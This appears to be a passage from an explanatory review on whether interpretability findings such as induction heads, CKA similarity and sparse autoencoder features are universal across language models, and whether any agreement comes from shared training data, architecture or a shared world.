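Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba completes a repeated phrase. Suppose the text contains "Dursley was" and the model later reaches "urs" again. A transformer's induction head would look up the information that an earlier head stored at the first "ley". Mamba has no attention heads. Instead, each layer mixes a token's vector with those of the few tokens before it, a step called a local convolution, and then updates its running state.

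To find out where the information travels, the researchers changed the earlier "ley" to a different token, fed the resulting values into one part of the network at a time, and measured how much the score for "ley" fell. It fell most when they fed the values into the running state in layer 17. The information entered this state at the token after "ley" ("was" in the example), where the convolution had combined "urs" and "ley".

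| Level | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Completes the repeated phrase | Completes the repeated phrase |
| Algorithm | Stores each token with its predecessor and looks up the pair later | Stores each token with its predecessor and looks up the pair later |
| Where it stores the pair | At the second token of the pair | One token later |
| Components | Two attention heads | A local convolution and a running state |

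The delay isn't necessary, since Mamba could in principle store the pair as soon as it reads "ley". Wang and colleagues don't know what causes the delay, but they saw signs of it in another task. The shared text and tokenizer may well explain why both models learned to look up pairs, but they can't explain the delay, which only Mamba has.

### How much detail should a comparison include?

The more detailed the description of a mechanism, the fewer models share it, from almost all models when the description is very general to almost none when it includes every neuron. Even the difference between Clock and Pizza is open to dispute. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets a number be identified from its remainders after division by several others.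 In both, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the groups' contributions combine to give the final scores.

Both descriptions can be correct. The abstract one explains what the two kinds of network have in common, but only the more detailed one explains why a Pizza network is more likely to make mistakes on numbers that are nearly opposite each other.

The same applies to the shuffling task. Both of the algorithms that Li and colleagues found combine moves in longer and longer stretches, so the models are the same at that level of description. But to predict how a model will fail on sequences longer than those it trained on, we also need to know whether it uses the parity shortcut, and the training data alone doesn't determine that.

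## How much agreement is there before a model has learned anything?

Untrained networks agree strongly by some common measures of similarity and hardly at all by others. This agreement comes from their architecture and from the text researchers use to test them. It can't come from training text, because the networks haven't been trained on any.

Data enters a comparison between models twice, first as training text and later as test text. Suppose that two networks with different random weights process "The ski season starts in December", "The ski season ends in March" and "Photosynthesis requires light". Each network assigns every token a random vector and reuses it whenever the token appears. The first two sentences share four words, so in both networks their averaged vectors are closer to each other than to the third sentence's. The networks agree on which sentences are alike without having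 learned anything about skiing.

An untrained control repeats a comparison on networks with random weights. Agreement that is already present there can't be evidence about what networks learn.

### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers can't compare two models' vectors number by number, because the vectors may differ in length and each model has its own coordinate system. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the models arrange the same inputs. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average vector and then takes the dot product of every pair of inputs, which gives a table of similarities. CKA measures how closely the two tables match:

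CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Here *X* and *Y* are tables of the two models' centred vectors, with one row per input, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same up to scale and 0 if they are unrelated. Rotating a model's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) applied CKA to 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded each model's vectors at the last token before its answer. As a control, they also compared untrained versions of the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Pairs of untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained pairs.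 Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from architecture and that training makes models less similar.

The trained models' representations were similar mostly in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

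### How far to trust the 0.864

The comparison between 0.864 and 0.612 is unclear, partly because Usama and Chang don't state which layers the 0.612 comes from. They also report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers of trained models, higher than the untrained score. Their figure for deep layers, 0.917, is hard to reconcile with the 0.274 for later processing.

CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs and long vectors. For two sets of completely unrelated random vectors, it comes out at about

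*d* / (*n* + *d*)

where *n* is the number of inputs and *d* the length of the vectors. Mistral-7B, one of the models in the study, has vectors of 4,096 numbers. With 800 problems, pure noise of that length would score about 0.84. Real vectors vary mainly along a much smaller number of directions, which lowers this floor, but the floor may well differ between trained and untrained models. Usama and Chang acknowledge the problem and suggest that centring the vectors reduces it, but the formula already assumes centred vectors.

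Their second measure compared nearest neighbors. For each problem, they listed the few problems with the nearest vectors in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was 59.2% for untrained pairs and 43.5% for trained ones. Chance alone would give about 1%, so the untrained models' agreement is real, even if 0.864 exaggerates it.

Usama and Chang credit learning with creating the agreement because CKA is 0.000 at the embedding layer, before any processing, and rises in later layers. But CKA also reaches 0.864 in their untrained networks. They attribute the zero to differences between tokenizers. More probably, every prompt ended with the same token, such as the colon after "Answer", which would leave no differences between problems to compare at that layer.

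They also expect findings about early processing, such as induction heads, to carry over between architectures, because early layers have high CKA. This doesn't follow, since the untrained models score almost as high and have no induction heads.

### Why another measure gives almost zero

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, found almost no agreement between untrained networks. They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models by the direction from one input's vector to another's. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the vectors that two models give to input *i*, the measure is

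displacement similarity = cos(*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ, *b*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)

Untrained networks scored near zero on a measure of agreement that equals 1 if moving from caption *i* to caption *j* means moving in the same direction in both models. The average was 0.73 for pairs of trained language models reading photo captions, and 0.91 for averaged vectors of concepts such as "dog" and "cat".

The researchers reduced each model's vectors to the 500 directions in which they vary most, then rescaled them to vary equally in all 500, a step called whitening. They then fitted a single rotation from one model to the other on 10,000 items and measured the similarity on different items.

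Whitening alone could reconcile the two studies. Imagine two untrained networks whose vectors vary along 500 directions. One direction reflects the length of the text and accounts for 10% of the variation in both networks. The other 499 share the remaining 90% equally and have nothing in common between the networks. With plenty of inputs,

CKA = 0.1² / (0.1² + 499 × (0.9/499)²) ≈ 0.86

CKA squares the variances, so one strong direction outweighs hundreds of weak ones. After whitening, text length is one of 500 equally weighted directions, and the displacement similarity is about 1/500, or 0.002. The same two networks can therefore look very similar under CKA and unrelated under displacement similarity.

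These numbers are invented, and real untrained networks probably share more than one direction. But Usama and Chang's problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, and differences in length or layout could easily produce a few strong directions. The studies also used different test text, and Shang and colleagues averaged the language models' vectors over all tokens, while Usama and Chang used only the last token. Fitting the rotation on separate items also protects the displacement measure from chance matches. Shang and colleagues didn't compute CKA, so we don't know how their untrained networks would have scored on it.

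Their paper includes another measure that untrained networks do well on. It takes the difference between two models' vectors for one input and checks whether it points the same way as the difference for another input:

cos(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)

The score was between 0.87 and 0.96 for trained models and was also high for untrained ones. If the two models' average vectors are far apart, the gap between the averages dominates both differences for any inputs. Without the untrained control, someone could easily mistake the high score for an effect of learning.

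### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's vectors as combinations of a few features each, need the same control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model then explained each sampled feature based on passages where the feature was active. The researchers scored each explanation by how well the language model could use it to tell correctly marked passages from incorrectly marked ones.

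In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights largely overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest model. In another control, the researchers replaced the token vectors with fresh noise at every position, so two occurrences of the same word had different vectors. Scores then fell to about chance. Interpretable features therefore required each token to have a consistent vector, but didn't require any training.

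Explanation scores didn't separate the trained models from the random ones because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to explain, even in a random network. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training, one feature responded to the word "trainers" whether the passage was about tennis coaching, medical simulators or running shoes. Features in random networks mostly stayed this narrow at every depth. In trained models, later layers had more features that responded to many different tokens, and some of these were still easy to explain. A measure of how widely a feature's activity spreads over tokens did separate the trained models from the random ones.

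Wang and colleagues found near-perfect feature matches between Pythia and Mamba, but most were single-token features, and untrained versions of both models with the same tokenizer might share many of those. The more complex features matched less closely but are better evidence of shared learning.

Heap and colleagues also point to earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Rare words often correspond to distinct concepts, so a feature that merely detects a word can look meaningful. A useful chess concept such as a fork doesn't correspond to a single symbol in the record of a game.

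The amount of agreement also depends on how researchers draw the random weights. Heap and colleagues found that random networks resembled trained models more when their weights were on the same scale as the trained weights than when they had Pythia's actual starting weights. Usama and Chang don't state how they drew their random weights.

A later study randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept them close to random values, and trained the rest on vectors from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They report these scores:

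| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one version, each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. That leaves considerable room for learning, so "partly random" overstates the randomness. Still, the small gaps make it hard to treat high scores as proof that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

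Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent ones. If autoencoders trained on two language models also recover mainly the most frequent features, those features may match well even though the autoencoders miss rarer ones, which could differ between the models.

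### Does a shared objective bring models together?

Instead of comparing vectors for fixed inputs, researchers can change the input and measure how the output responds. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* did this for eight text encoders, whose responses to missing words became much more alike after identical further training. The training was contrastive, which means that it pulled the vectors of matching sentences together and pushed others apart. The study describes the loss of accuracy by a decay rate *k*:

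score with noise / score without noise ≈ *e*^(−*k* × share of words removed)

Before the shared training, the eight encoders' rates ranged from 2.1 to 9.7. Afterwards, all eight were between 1.41 and 1.57. At a rate of 1.5, an encoder keeps about 74% of its score when a fifth of the words are missing.

The study attributes the convergence to the training objective. That is plausible, but the eight encoders also learned from the same 50,000 sentence pairs, so the experiment changed the objective and the data together. Nine published encoders with contrastive training had rates in the same narrow range. Several developers trained them on their own datasets, which favours the objective as the cause, although those datasets may overlap. If the objective is the cause, the convergence comes from the learner.

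Tokenization limited the effect for wrong characters, because altering one character typically changed about three tokens, whereas deleting a word changed one or two. The spread under character noise was 14.2% among the nine published encoders, but only 5.6% within one group that shared a tokenizer. An encoder that reads individual characters kept 70% of its score when a tenth of the characters were wrong, compared with an average of 53% for three encoders that read word pieces.

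Eighteen generative language models showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The change in their next-token probabilities had a spread of 2.0% across models when words were missing and 4.8% when characters were wrong.

None of these comparisons included networks with random weights. The study's "untrained encoders" had received ordinary pretraining and lacked only the contrastive stage. Random networks might also share a response to missing words. If a network averages unrelated random word vectors of equal length, removing a share *ε* of the words leaves a cosine of about √(1 − *ε*) between the old and new averages, whichever random vectors it uses. A common curve can therefore arise without a common objective or any learning, although this example measures cosine and the study used an accuracy score.

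### What a proper control requires

A proper control uses untrained networks of the same architectures, with several random seeds and a stated scale for the weights. The untrained networks must receive the same inputs, through the same tokenizers, as the trained models. The number of inputs must also match, because it affects the baseline score of measures such as CKA.

Researchers also need to measure what the networks compute, since similar vectors may contain information that a model barely uses. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's vectors whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers, depending on the problems tested.

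Induction heads are easy to distinguish from an untrained baseline. In an untrained transformer, attention is spread roughly evenly over the earlier tokens, so a head reading a random block of 50 tokens for the second time would have a prefix-matching score of about 0.014. A perfect induction head scores 1 on the same input. Since both networks receive the same repeated block, the difference comes from a copying mechanism that only the trained network has.

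An untrained control can rule out the architecture and the test text as the source of an agreement, but not the training text. Even if the untrained models show no agreement, the control can't show whether the trained models' agreement comes from the data or from learning. Llama 3's number vectors, for example, have no systematic peaks before training, but the peaks they acquire could come solely from how often numbers appear in the training text.

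## If the data causes the agreement, is it still universality?

Agreement caused by shared data can count as universality if the claim states which data and which learners it covers. Not everyone would agree. Some researchers call any recurring mechanism universal and treat its cause as a separate question. Others doubt that agreement among models trained on much the same text is evidence of anything general, because the models aren't independent. Still others hold that a mechanism can be universal only relative to certain networks and certain text.

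Few papers defend one of these positions by name, though several lean towards one. In 2020, Olah and colleagues claimed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim that leaves the cause open. Usama and Chang are closer to the doubters. They describe the similarity that remains after training as "the residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics" and deny that it shows convergence on a common model of reality. Trott is closest to the relative view, since he wants researchers to identify which design properties of a model predict which mechanisms.

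### Eyes under the same light

The usual example of convergent evolution is the eyes of humans and octopuses. Both have a single lens, although the last common ancestor of the two species had at most simple light-sensitive organs. Both lineages had to see by the same light, and biologists treat that shared pressure as part of the explanation while still calling the result convergence. People who define universality without reference to its cause can make the same argument about induction heads: repetition in text explains why the heads form, but they still form in one network after another.

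Whether the shared pressure makes the result less informative depends on what one hopes to learn. We can learn something from similar eyes about optics, and about which designs evolution can reach from different starting points. We learn less about how natural selection works, and would learn even less if a camera-like eye were the only good way to see. Insects show that there are other ways, since they live in the same light but have compound eyes with many small lenses.

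The number of workable alternatives matters for networks too. If only one mechanism can handle a training set, ten networks that master the task will all have that mechanism, however they learn, so their agreement shows only that they learned the task. Now suppose that two mechanisms work equally well. If each network independently had an even chance of learning either one, the chance that all ten would match is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 500. Agreement would then be strong evidence that these networks tend to learn one mechanism over the other. The shuffling task in Li and colleagues' experiments allowed two algorithms, and the GPT-2 models split about evenly between them.

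*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows theoretically that training can produce agreement the data doesn't require. It analyses a simplified model, the embedded deep linear network, in which separately trained networks can arrive at perfectly matching representations. Most of the weight settings that minimise the loss don't match in this way, so a good fit to the data can't explain the match by itself. Something in the training process must favour the matching solutions. Real language models are much more complicated, but the example shows that we can't conclude the data made networks agree just because they were trained on related data.

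Details that differ between the converging cases can also help identify causes. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a blind spot. In the octopus eye, they run behind those cells, so there is no blind spot. Light explains why both eyes have a lens, but not why their nerve fibres are arranged differently. The one-token delay in Mamba's version of induction is a similar clue.

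Calling every recurring mechanism universal is a choice about a word, so evidence can't refute it, but evidence can show that the choice is unhelpful. Anyone who uses the label to predict what an unexamined model contains needs to know when the mechanism won't appear. A mechanism may be missing because the shared pressure that produced it elsewhere is absent, much as cave fish lost their eyes in the dark. For example, small transformers don't form induction heads when their training text has too little repetition. Someone who holds this position should respond to such cases by adding conditions to the claim, and each condition brings it closer to the relative view.

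### A hundred models or one observation?

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and descent customs in some 350 societies. When two customs tended to occur together, he inferred that they were connected. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the cases were independent, since some societies might have copied their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. If ten societies took a custom from the same neighbour, they are closer to one independent case than to ten. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

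Trott argues that interpretability researchers usually want conclusions about a population of models but can only study a sample. Companies and research groups built the available models for their own purposes, so the sample probably isn't representative of the models that could exist. He compares this to cognitive science, which has relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Shared training text adds a separate problem. Even a large and varied sample, such as a hundred different language models, gives less evidence of universality if the developers all drew on Common Crawl, because the models aren't independent.

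Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss of evidence. If every pair among *n* observations has the same correlation ρ, then

effective number of observations = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

A hundred models count as a hundred observations when ρ is 0, as about nine when it is 0.1, as two when it is 0.5, and as one when it is 1. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding models hardly helps once there are many.

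However, ρ depends on the question. Trott's experiment used nine random seeds at each of four model sizes, all trained on one corpus. That gives him nine cases at each size for testing whether the starting weights affect previous-token heads, and four sizes for testing whether size does. He has only one case for testing whether the training text does, and more seeds wouldn't add another. The claim that a hundred agreeing models are "really" one observation is therefore correct for questions about other text but wrong for questions about other seeds.

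Galton's problem also fits some patterns better than others. One society can copy a custom from another, but a network can't copy an induction head from its training text, which contains repeated phrases but no attention heads. Each network has to build the head from random weights, so independent evolution, as in the octopus, is a better comparison than a borrowed custom. The peaks in number vectors are closer to a borrowed custom, because the frequencies of numbers in the text already have those peaks. Models can also inherit mechanisms directly, for example when two developers fine-tune the same base model.

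Anthropologists deal with Galton's problem by choosing societies from separate regions or by accounting for how they are related. Trott suggests something similar for language models, a typology or "phylogeny" that predicts which pairs of models will share mechanisms. Unlike Tylor, researchers who study models can also train new ones on text they choose. Someone who holds the independence objection should give it less weight if a mechanism forms again in models whose training text lacks the statistic they suspect of causing it, or if the agreement persists across corpora that vary widely in that statistic, but not if the only new evidence is another ten models trained on filtered web pages.

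### Universal for which models?

On the relative view, a claim of universality has the form "mechanism *M* forms in learners of type *L* trained on data of type *D*". For induction heads, *L* might be transformers with at least two layers and *D* text with enough reliable repetition. The claim is still informative with these conditions, just as it is useful to know that water boils at 100 °C even though this is true only at sea-level pressure.

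*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) shows why *L* has to be part of the claim. The study trained predictors on top of several vision models to forecast how a scene would change, using the same objective each time. The predictors based on vision transformers converged on similar representations, but the one based on a ResNet, an older convolutional design, diverged from them. A researcher who had tested only vision transformers might have attributed all of the agreement to the shared objective.

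The relative view has its own weakness. Any mechanism is universal for a narrow enough range, so a researcher can always redraw the range to leave out an exception. To prevent this, researchers have to state the range before they look, and it has to include models that nobody has examined yet. Someone who holds this view should start to doubt it if the stated range shrinks with every new model, because the claim would then be little more than a list of past results. They should also call a mechanism universal without qualification if it survives every change of data and learner that anyone tries.

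### Can the credit be divided?

Another response is that the dispute rests on a false choice between data and learning. A mechanism such as an induction head is the learner's solution to a problem in the text, so it depends on both. Asking how much of it is due to the text would then be like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

In a simplified version of the induction results, a model scores 1 if it forms induction heads and 0 if it doesn't, and it needs both repetitive text and at least two layers to form them. Removing the repetition lowers the score by 1, and so does removing the second layer. The two contributions seem to add up to 2, although the model's total score was only 1.

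Researchers can still explain why some models have the mechanism and others don't, but the explanation depends on which models they compare. Suppose that a share *p* of models have enough layers and a share *q* have repetitive text, and that the two are unrelated. Then

share of the variation due to text = *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

share of the variation due to layers = *q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*)

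and the rest belongs to the combination. If 90% of the models have enough layers and 50% have repetitive text, text accounts for 82% of the variation and layers for 9%. If the two percentages are the other way round, layers account for 82% and text for 9%. The mechanism and its causes are the same in both groups. Published language models nearly all have many layers and repetitive text, so a survey of them contains almost no variation of either kind and can't show which matters.

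The argument works for induction heads, and for the readable remainders that only some networks learn from numbers in text. It fails for patterns that exist without a learner, such as the peaks in Fu and colleagues' tally of numbers, because no interaction between learner and data produced them. When the same peaks appear in a language model, the data reading of them is correct.

The circle of months is an intermediate case. Someone has to factorise a table of word counts to see it, and that calculation is a very basic learner. But the circle also appears when a transformer replaces the calculation, so it depends little on the choice of learner. At the opposite extreme, two untrained networks can agree strongly on some measures. The interaction argument is therefore correct about many mechanisms, but researchers have to check it case by case.

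### One world behind all the data

Perhaps training texts resemble each other because they describe the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, including images as well as text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is correct, shared data is a much weaker objection to universality. The agreement would still come from the data, but it would reflect a regularity in the world that any sufficiently rich corpus would contain.

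Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. As models have to perform more tasks, fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, which narrows the range of solutions further. The pressure from tasks comes mainly from the data, but size and the tendency towards simplicity are properties of the learner, so the hypothesis attributes convergence to data and learner together.

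They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events, such as snowfall and skiing.
2. A medium such as photography or language assigns exactly one observation to each event, and never the same one to two different events.
3. A learner sees pairs of observations and judges whether they occurred close together in time or whether someone paired them at random. It does best when its vectors satisfy

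   dot product of *a* and *b* = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] + constant

4. Because the observations are only new labels for the events, the probabilities on the right are the same in every medium. A learner that sees photographs and a learner that reads words therefore end up with the same dot products, up to a constant.

If snow and skiing occur together three times as often as chance predicts, their pictures and their words do too, and both learners arrive at log 3, or about 1.1, plus their constants. The logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information, nearly equals the normalised co-occurrence from which Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months. For two words that appear together 1.2 times as often as chance predicts, both quantities are 0.18.

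As a test on real data, Huh and colleagues derived vectors for colours from how often the colours appear together in photographs. The resulting layout roughly matched the layout of colours in language models, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

The second step is the weak point. If language only relabels events, text and the world have identical statistics, so the idealised world can't show which of them causes the agreement. Real text isn't a plain relabelling, since it mentions green bananas disproportionately often, and Huh and colleagues accept that their proof doesn't cover such cases. They note that a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse. They suggest that two models can agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

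Philosophical critics have focused on the word "reality". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but distinguishes this from the claim that the structure represents the world accurately. It adds that plenty of writing doesn't record observations of the world. For instance, a stereotype that appears in every corpus could make models agree without making any of them right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from observed convergence. It allows a more modest reading, in which models converge on the statistics of whatever process generates their observations. This reading is hard to distinguish from the data reading.

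### Do text and image models really agree?

Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 images on Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, they listed the ten others whose vectors were nearest in a vision model. For its caption, they listed the ten nearest in a language model, and then counted the overlap:

score = number of neighbours on both lists / 10, averaged over all the pairs

Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Unrelated vectors would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign that the models differ in important ways.

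In 2026 two groups reported that the evidence was weaker than it looked. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways in which larger models can appear more similar by chance. CKA and similar measures give inflated scores when vectors are long and inputs are few. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs.

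To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to pair captions with the wrong images, recalculated the score, and repeated this many times. They counted only similarity above a threshold set by the shuffled scores. If a study reported the highest score across many layers, they used the highest shuffled score across layers too. After this correction, the trend towards global similarity largely disappeared. Models still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between those items did not match. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on these local neighbourhoods.

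Even the local agreement may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a collection of about a thousand images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because the collection contains nothing closer. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that mentions the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for ten neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

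Agreement did remain stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so that each list always covered the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and image models share broad categories, a correspondence "expected from overlapping internet data". On a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions increased agreement only until they reached 100 to 250 words. A vision model and a language model agreed only 51–58% as much as vision models did with each other on how to order the similarities between all the photographs.

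Language models agreed with each other far more closely. Within a category, six of them ordered the captions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The shared world cannot explain all of this agreement, because vision models learn from pictures of that same world. The extra agreement must come from something that language models share with each other but not with vision models. Shared training text could contribute, as could similar architectures and the test itself, since all six models read the same captions.

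Defenders of convergence have replied by changing what they measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that models agree more on which items are connected than on how far apart they are. The agreement on connections holds both among near neighbours and in the shortest network that links all the items. Shang and colleagues compared directions instead. Their measure, displacement similarity, averaged 0.31 between a language model given captions and a vision model given the photographs, and was 0.49 for whole concepts.

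Shang and colleagues also considered whether captions could explain the agreement between vision and language models. Some vision models, such as CLIP, learn from images with captions, but DINO, which learns from images alone, agreed with Llama 3 about as well as CLIP did (0.306 and 0.311). This rules out training on captions as the main cause, but the web could still influence the agreement in other ways, because people decide what to photograph and upload as well as what to write about. Shang and colleagues didn't test whether their result holds where the neighbour scores collapse, and they allow that the shared geometry may be only one of several that work well.

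Part of this disagreement is about what should count as the same representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the rival hypotheses describe the same pretrained models, and proposes describing what two models share by all the similarity criteria they satisfy. Universality would then be relative to the choice of measure as well as the choice of models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

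### Shared text or shared world?

Photographs and captions from the web can't show whether models agree because they share a world or because they share data. Giving models text with fewer words in common can help separate the two explanations. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared three BERT models with the same design, each trained on only one language: English, Chinese or French. The researchers gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, fitted a rotation between two models' representations of half of the book's roughly 1,650 sentences, and tested it on the other half.

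The average correlation between the rotated vectors was 0.115 relative to untrained models. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers. Zada and colleagues attribute the agreement to a shared world, since people who speak different languages have similar families, needs and surroundings. English and French matched each other better than either matched Chinese. This may not be due to the languages themselves, because online text in different languages also covers different topics, as they acknowledge. The book was professionally translated to preserve its meaning, which probably also raised the agreement.

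A more controlled approach is to construct the world that the training data describes. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, took the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and wrote seven geometric tasks about them, such as finding the distance between two cities or deciding whether two lines cross. Small transformers were trained only on code names for the cities and the answers to the questions, such as 769 for the distance between city 0865 and city 4879. The tasks shared the same world but differed in the statistics of their answers.

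Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways, and even two random seeds on the same task could differ considerably. Models trained on two or three tasks agreed much more, including those with no task in common. In the later layers, their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85. Nearly all the single-task models had learned their tasks well, so success alone didn't make them agree. (The exception was the line-crossing task, which models could learn only alongside another task.)

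This is the best evidence here that a shared world can produce agreement between models that see different data. It also shows that a shared world isn't sufficient, because models trained on only one task diverged even though they had the same cities. Park didn't vary the architecture, which he notes a full test of the hypothesis would require. His data also record the world without error, since every answer follows exactly from the coordinates. A corpus of travel writing would describe Paris far more often than most cities of its size.

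In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (August 2026) tested whether models can use the shared structure by training small networks to translate one language model's internal vectors into another's. For three pairs of models that generate text from left to right, the translated vector identified the right question out of 20 in 45–50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, with FLAN-T5 as the target, the result was no better than chance. FLAN-T5 has a different attention design.

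He then inserted translated vectors into the target model while it was generating text and checked whether its output resembled the original question. This worked for only one of the three pairs, from Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, in 23.3% of trials and in none of the control trials. The resemblance was also loose. For example, a vector for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle.

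Galton's problem comes up again in the statistics. The 23.3% is seven successes in 30 trials, but those trials were only ten questions, each run with three random seeds. Cárdenas Piepereit's significance test treats all 30 as independent and gives a *p*-value of 0.016, or 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs. The seven successes could have come from as few as three questions, in which case counting each question once would give an uncorrected *p*-value of 0.25. AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction, and independent researchers would need to repeat the work before anyone relied on it.

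The same study compared pairs of associated words with pairs of synonyms. Associated words were reliably close together at every tested layer in two of the four models, but synonyms were reliably close at every tested layer only in Mistral-7B. Words that often appear in the same passages needn't mean the same thing, so Cárdenas Piepereit thinks most of these models are closer to the statistics of their training text than to an abstract model of the world. He adds that he doesn't have the data to decide between these explanations.

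If models agree because they share a world, they should still agree when their corpora describe the same facts with different word statistics, and anyone who holds this view should reconsider if they don't. If the text causes the agreement, matching word statistics should produce it even when the corpora describe different facts. Park's experiment with cities is a small-scale version of the test with the same facts, and whether the models agreed depended on how many tasks each had to learn.

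## What does each reading predict about future frontier models?

Both readings predict that known mechanisms will form again when a developer trains a larger model of the usual kind on more of the usual text. Their predictions differ when only the text or only the learner changes. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, are changing both.

The data reading predicts that a finding about a mechanism will carry over to a new model as long as the training data still contains the statistic that produces the mechanism, and will stop holding if that statistic changes. The model's size makes no difference. On the learning reading, the mechanism should survive a change in training text because it reflects how networks solve a type of problem, but a new architecture or objective could remove it. The relative view supports predictions only for models within the range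 researchers have tested.

| Change in the new model | Data reading | Learning reading | Relative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, similar text | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over within the tested sizes |
| Text that lacks the relevant statistic | Fails | Carries over | No prediction without tests on such text |
| New architecture or objective, similar text | Carries over | May fail | No prediction without tests on such learners |

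Induction heads are already a counterexample to both simple readings, since they need both repetitive text and, normally, at least two layers. The relative view's caution about size is also reasonable, because only the largest of the eight published models that Fu and colleagues probed did well on remainders after division by 7.

### New kinds of training data

Besides web pages and books, frontier developers now train models with large-scale reinforcement learning, text written by other models, images, very long documents, and records of models using tools such as search engines. They rarely publish the proportions, so outsiders can only guess how the statistics of the training data have shifted.

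In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns from its own text, under a different objective from pretraining. Models that reason at length often restate the question and their intermediate results, so this text probably contains more repetition than web pages do.

Synthetic text could have the opposite effect on copying. If the model that generates it overuses common words, rare items become rarer. Chan and colleagues found that transformers relied more on context when the data contained many rare classes. Computer-generated arithmetic exercises may also use all numbers about equally often, which would reduce the surplus of round numbers that causes the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

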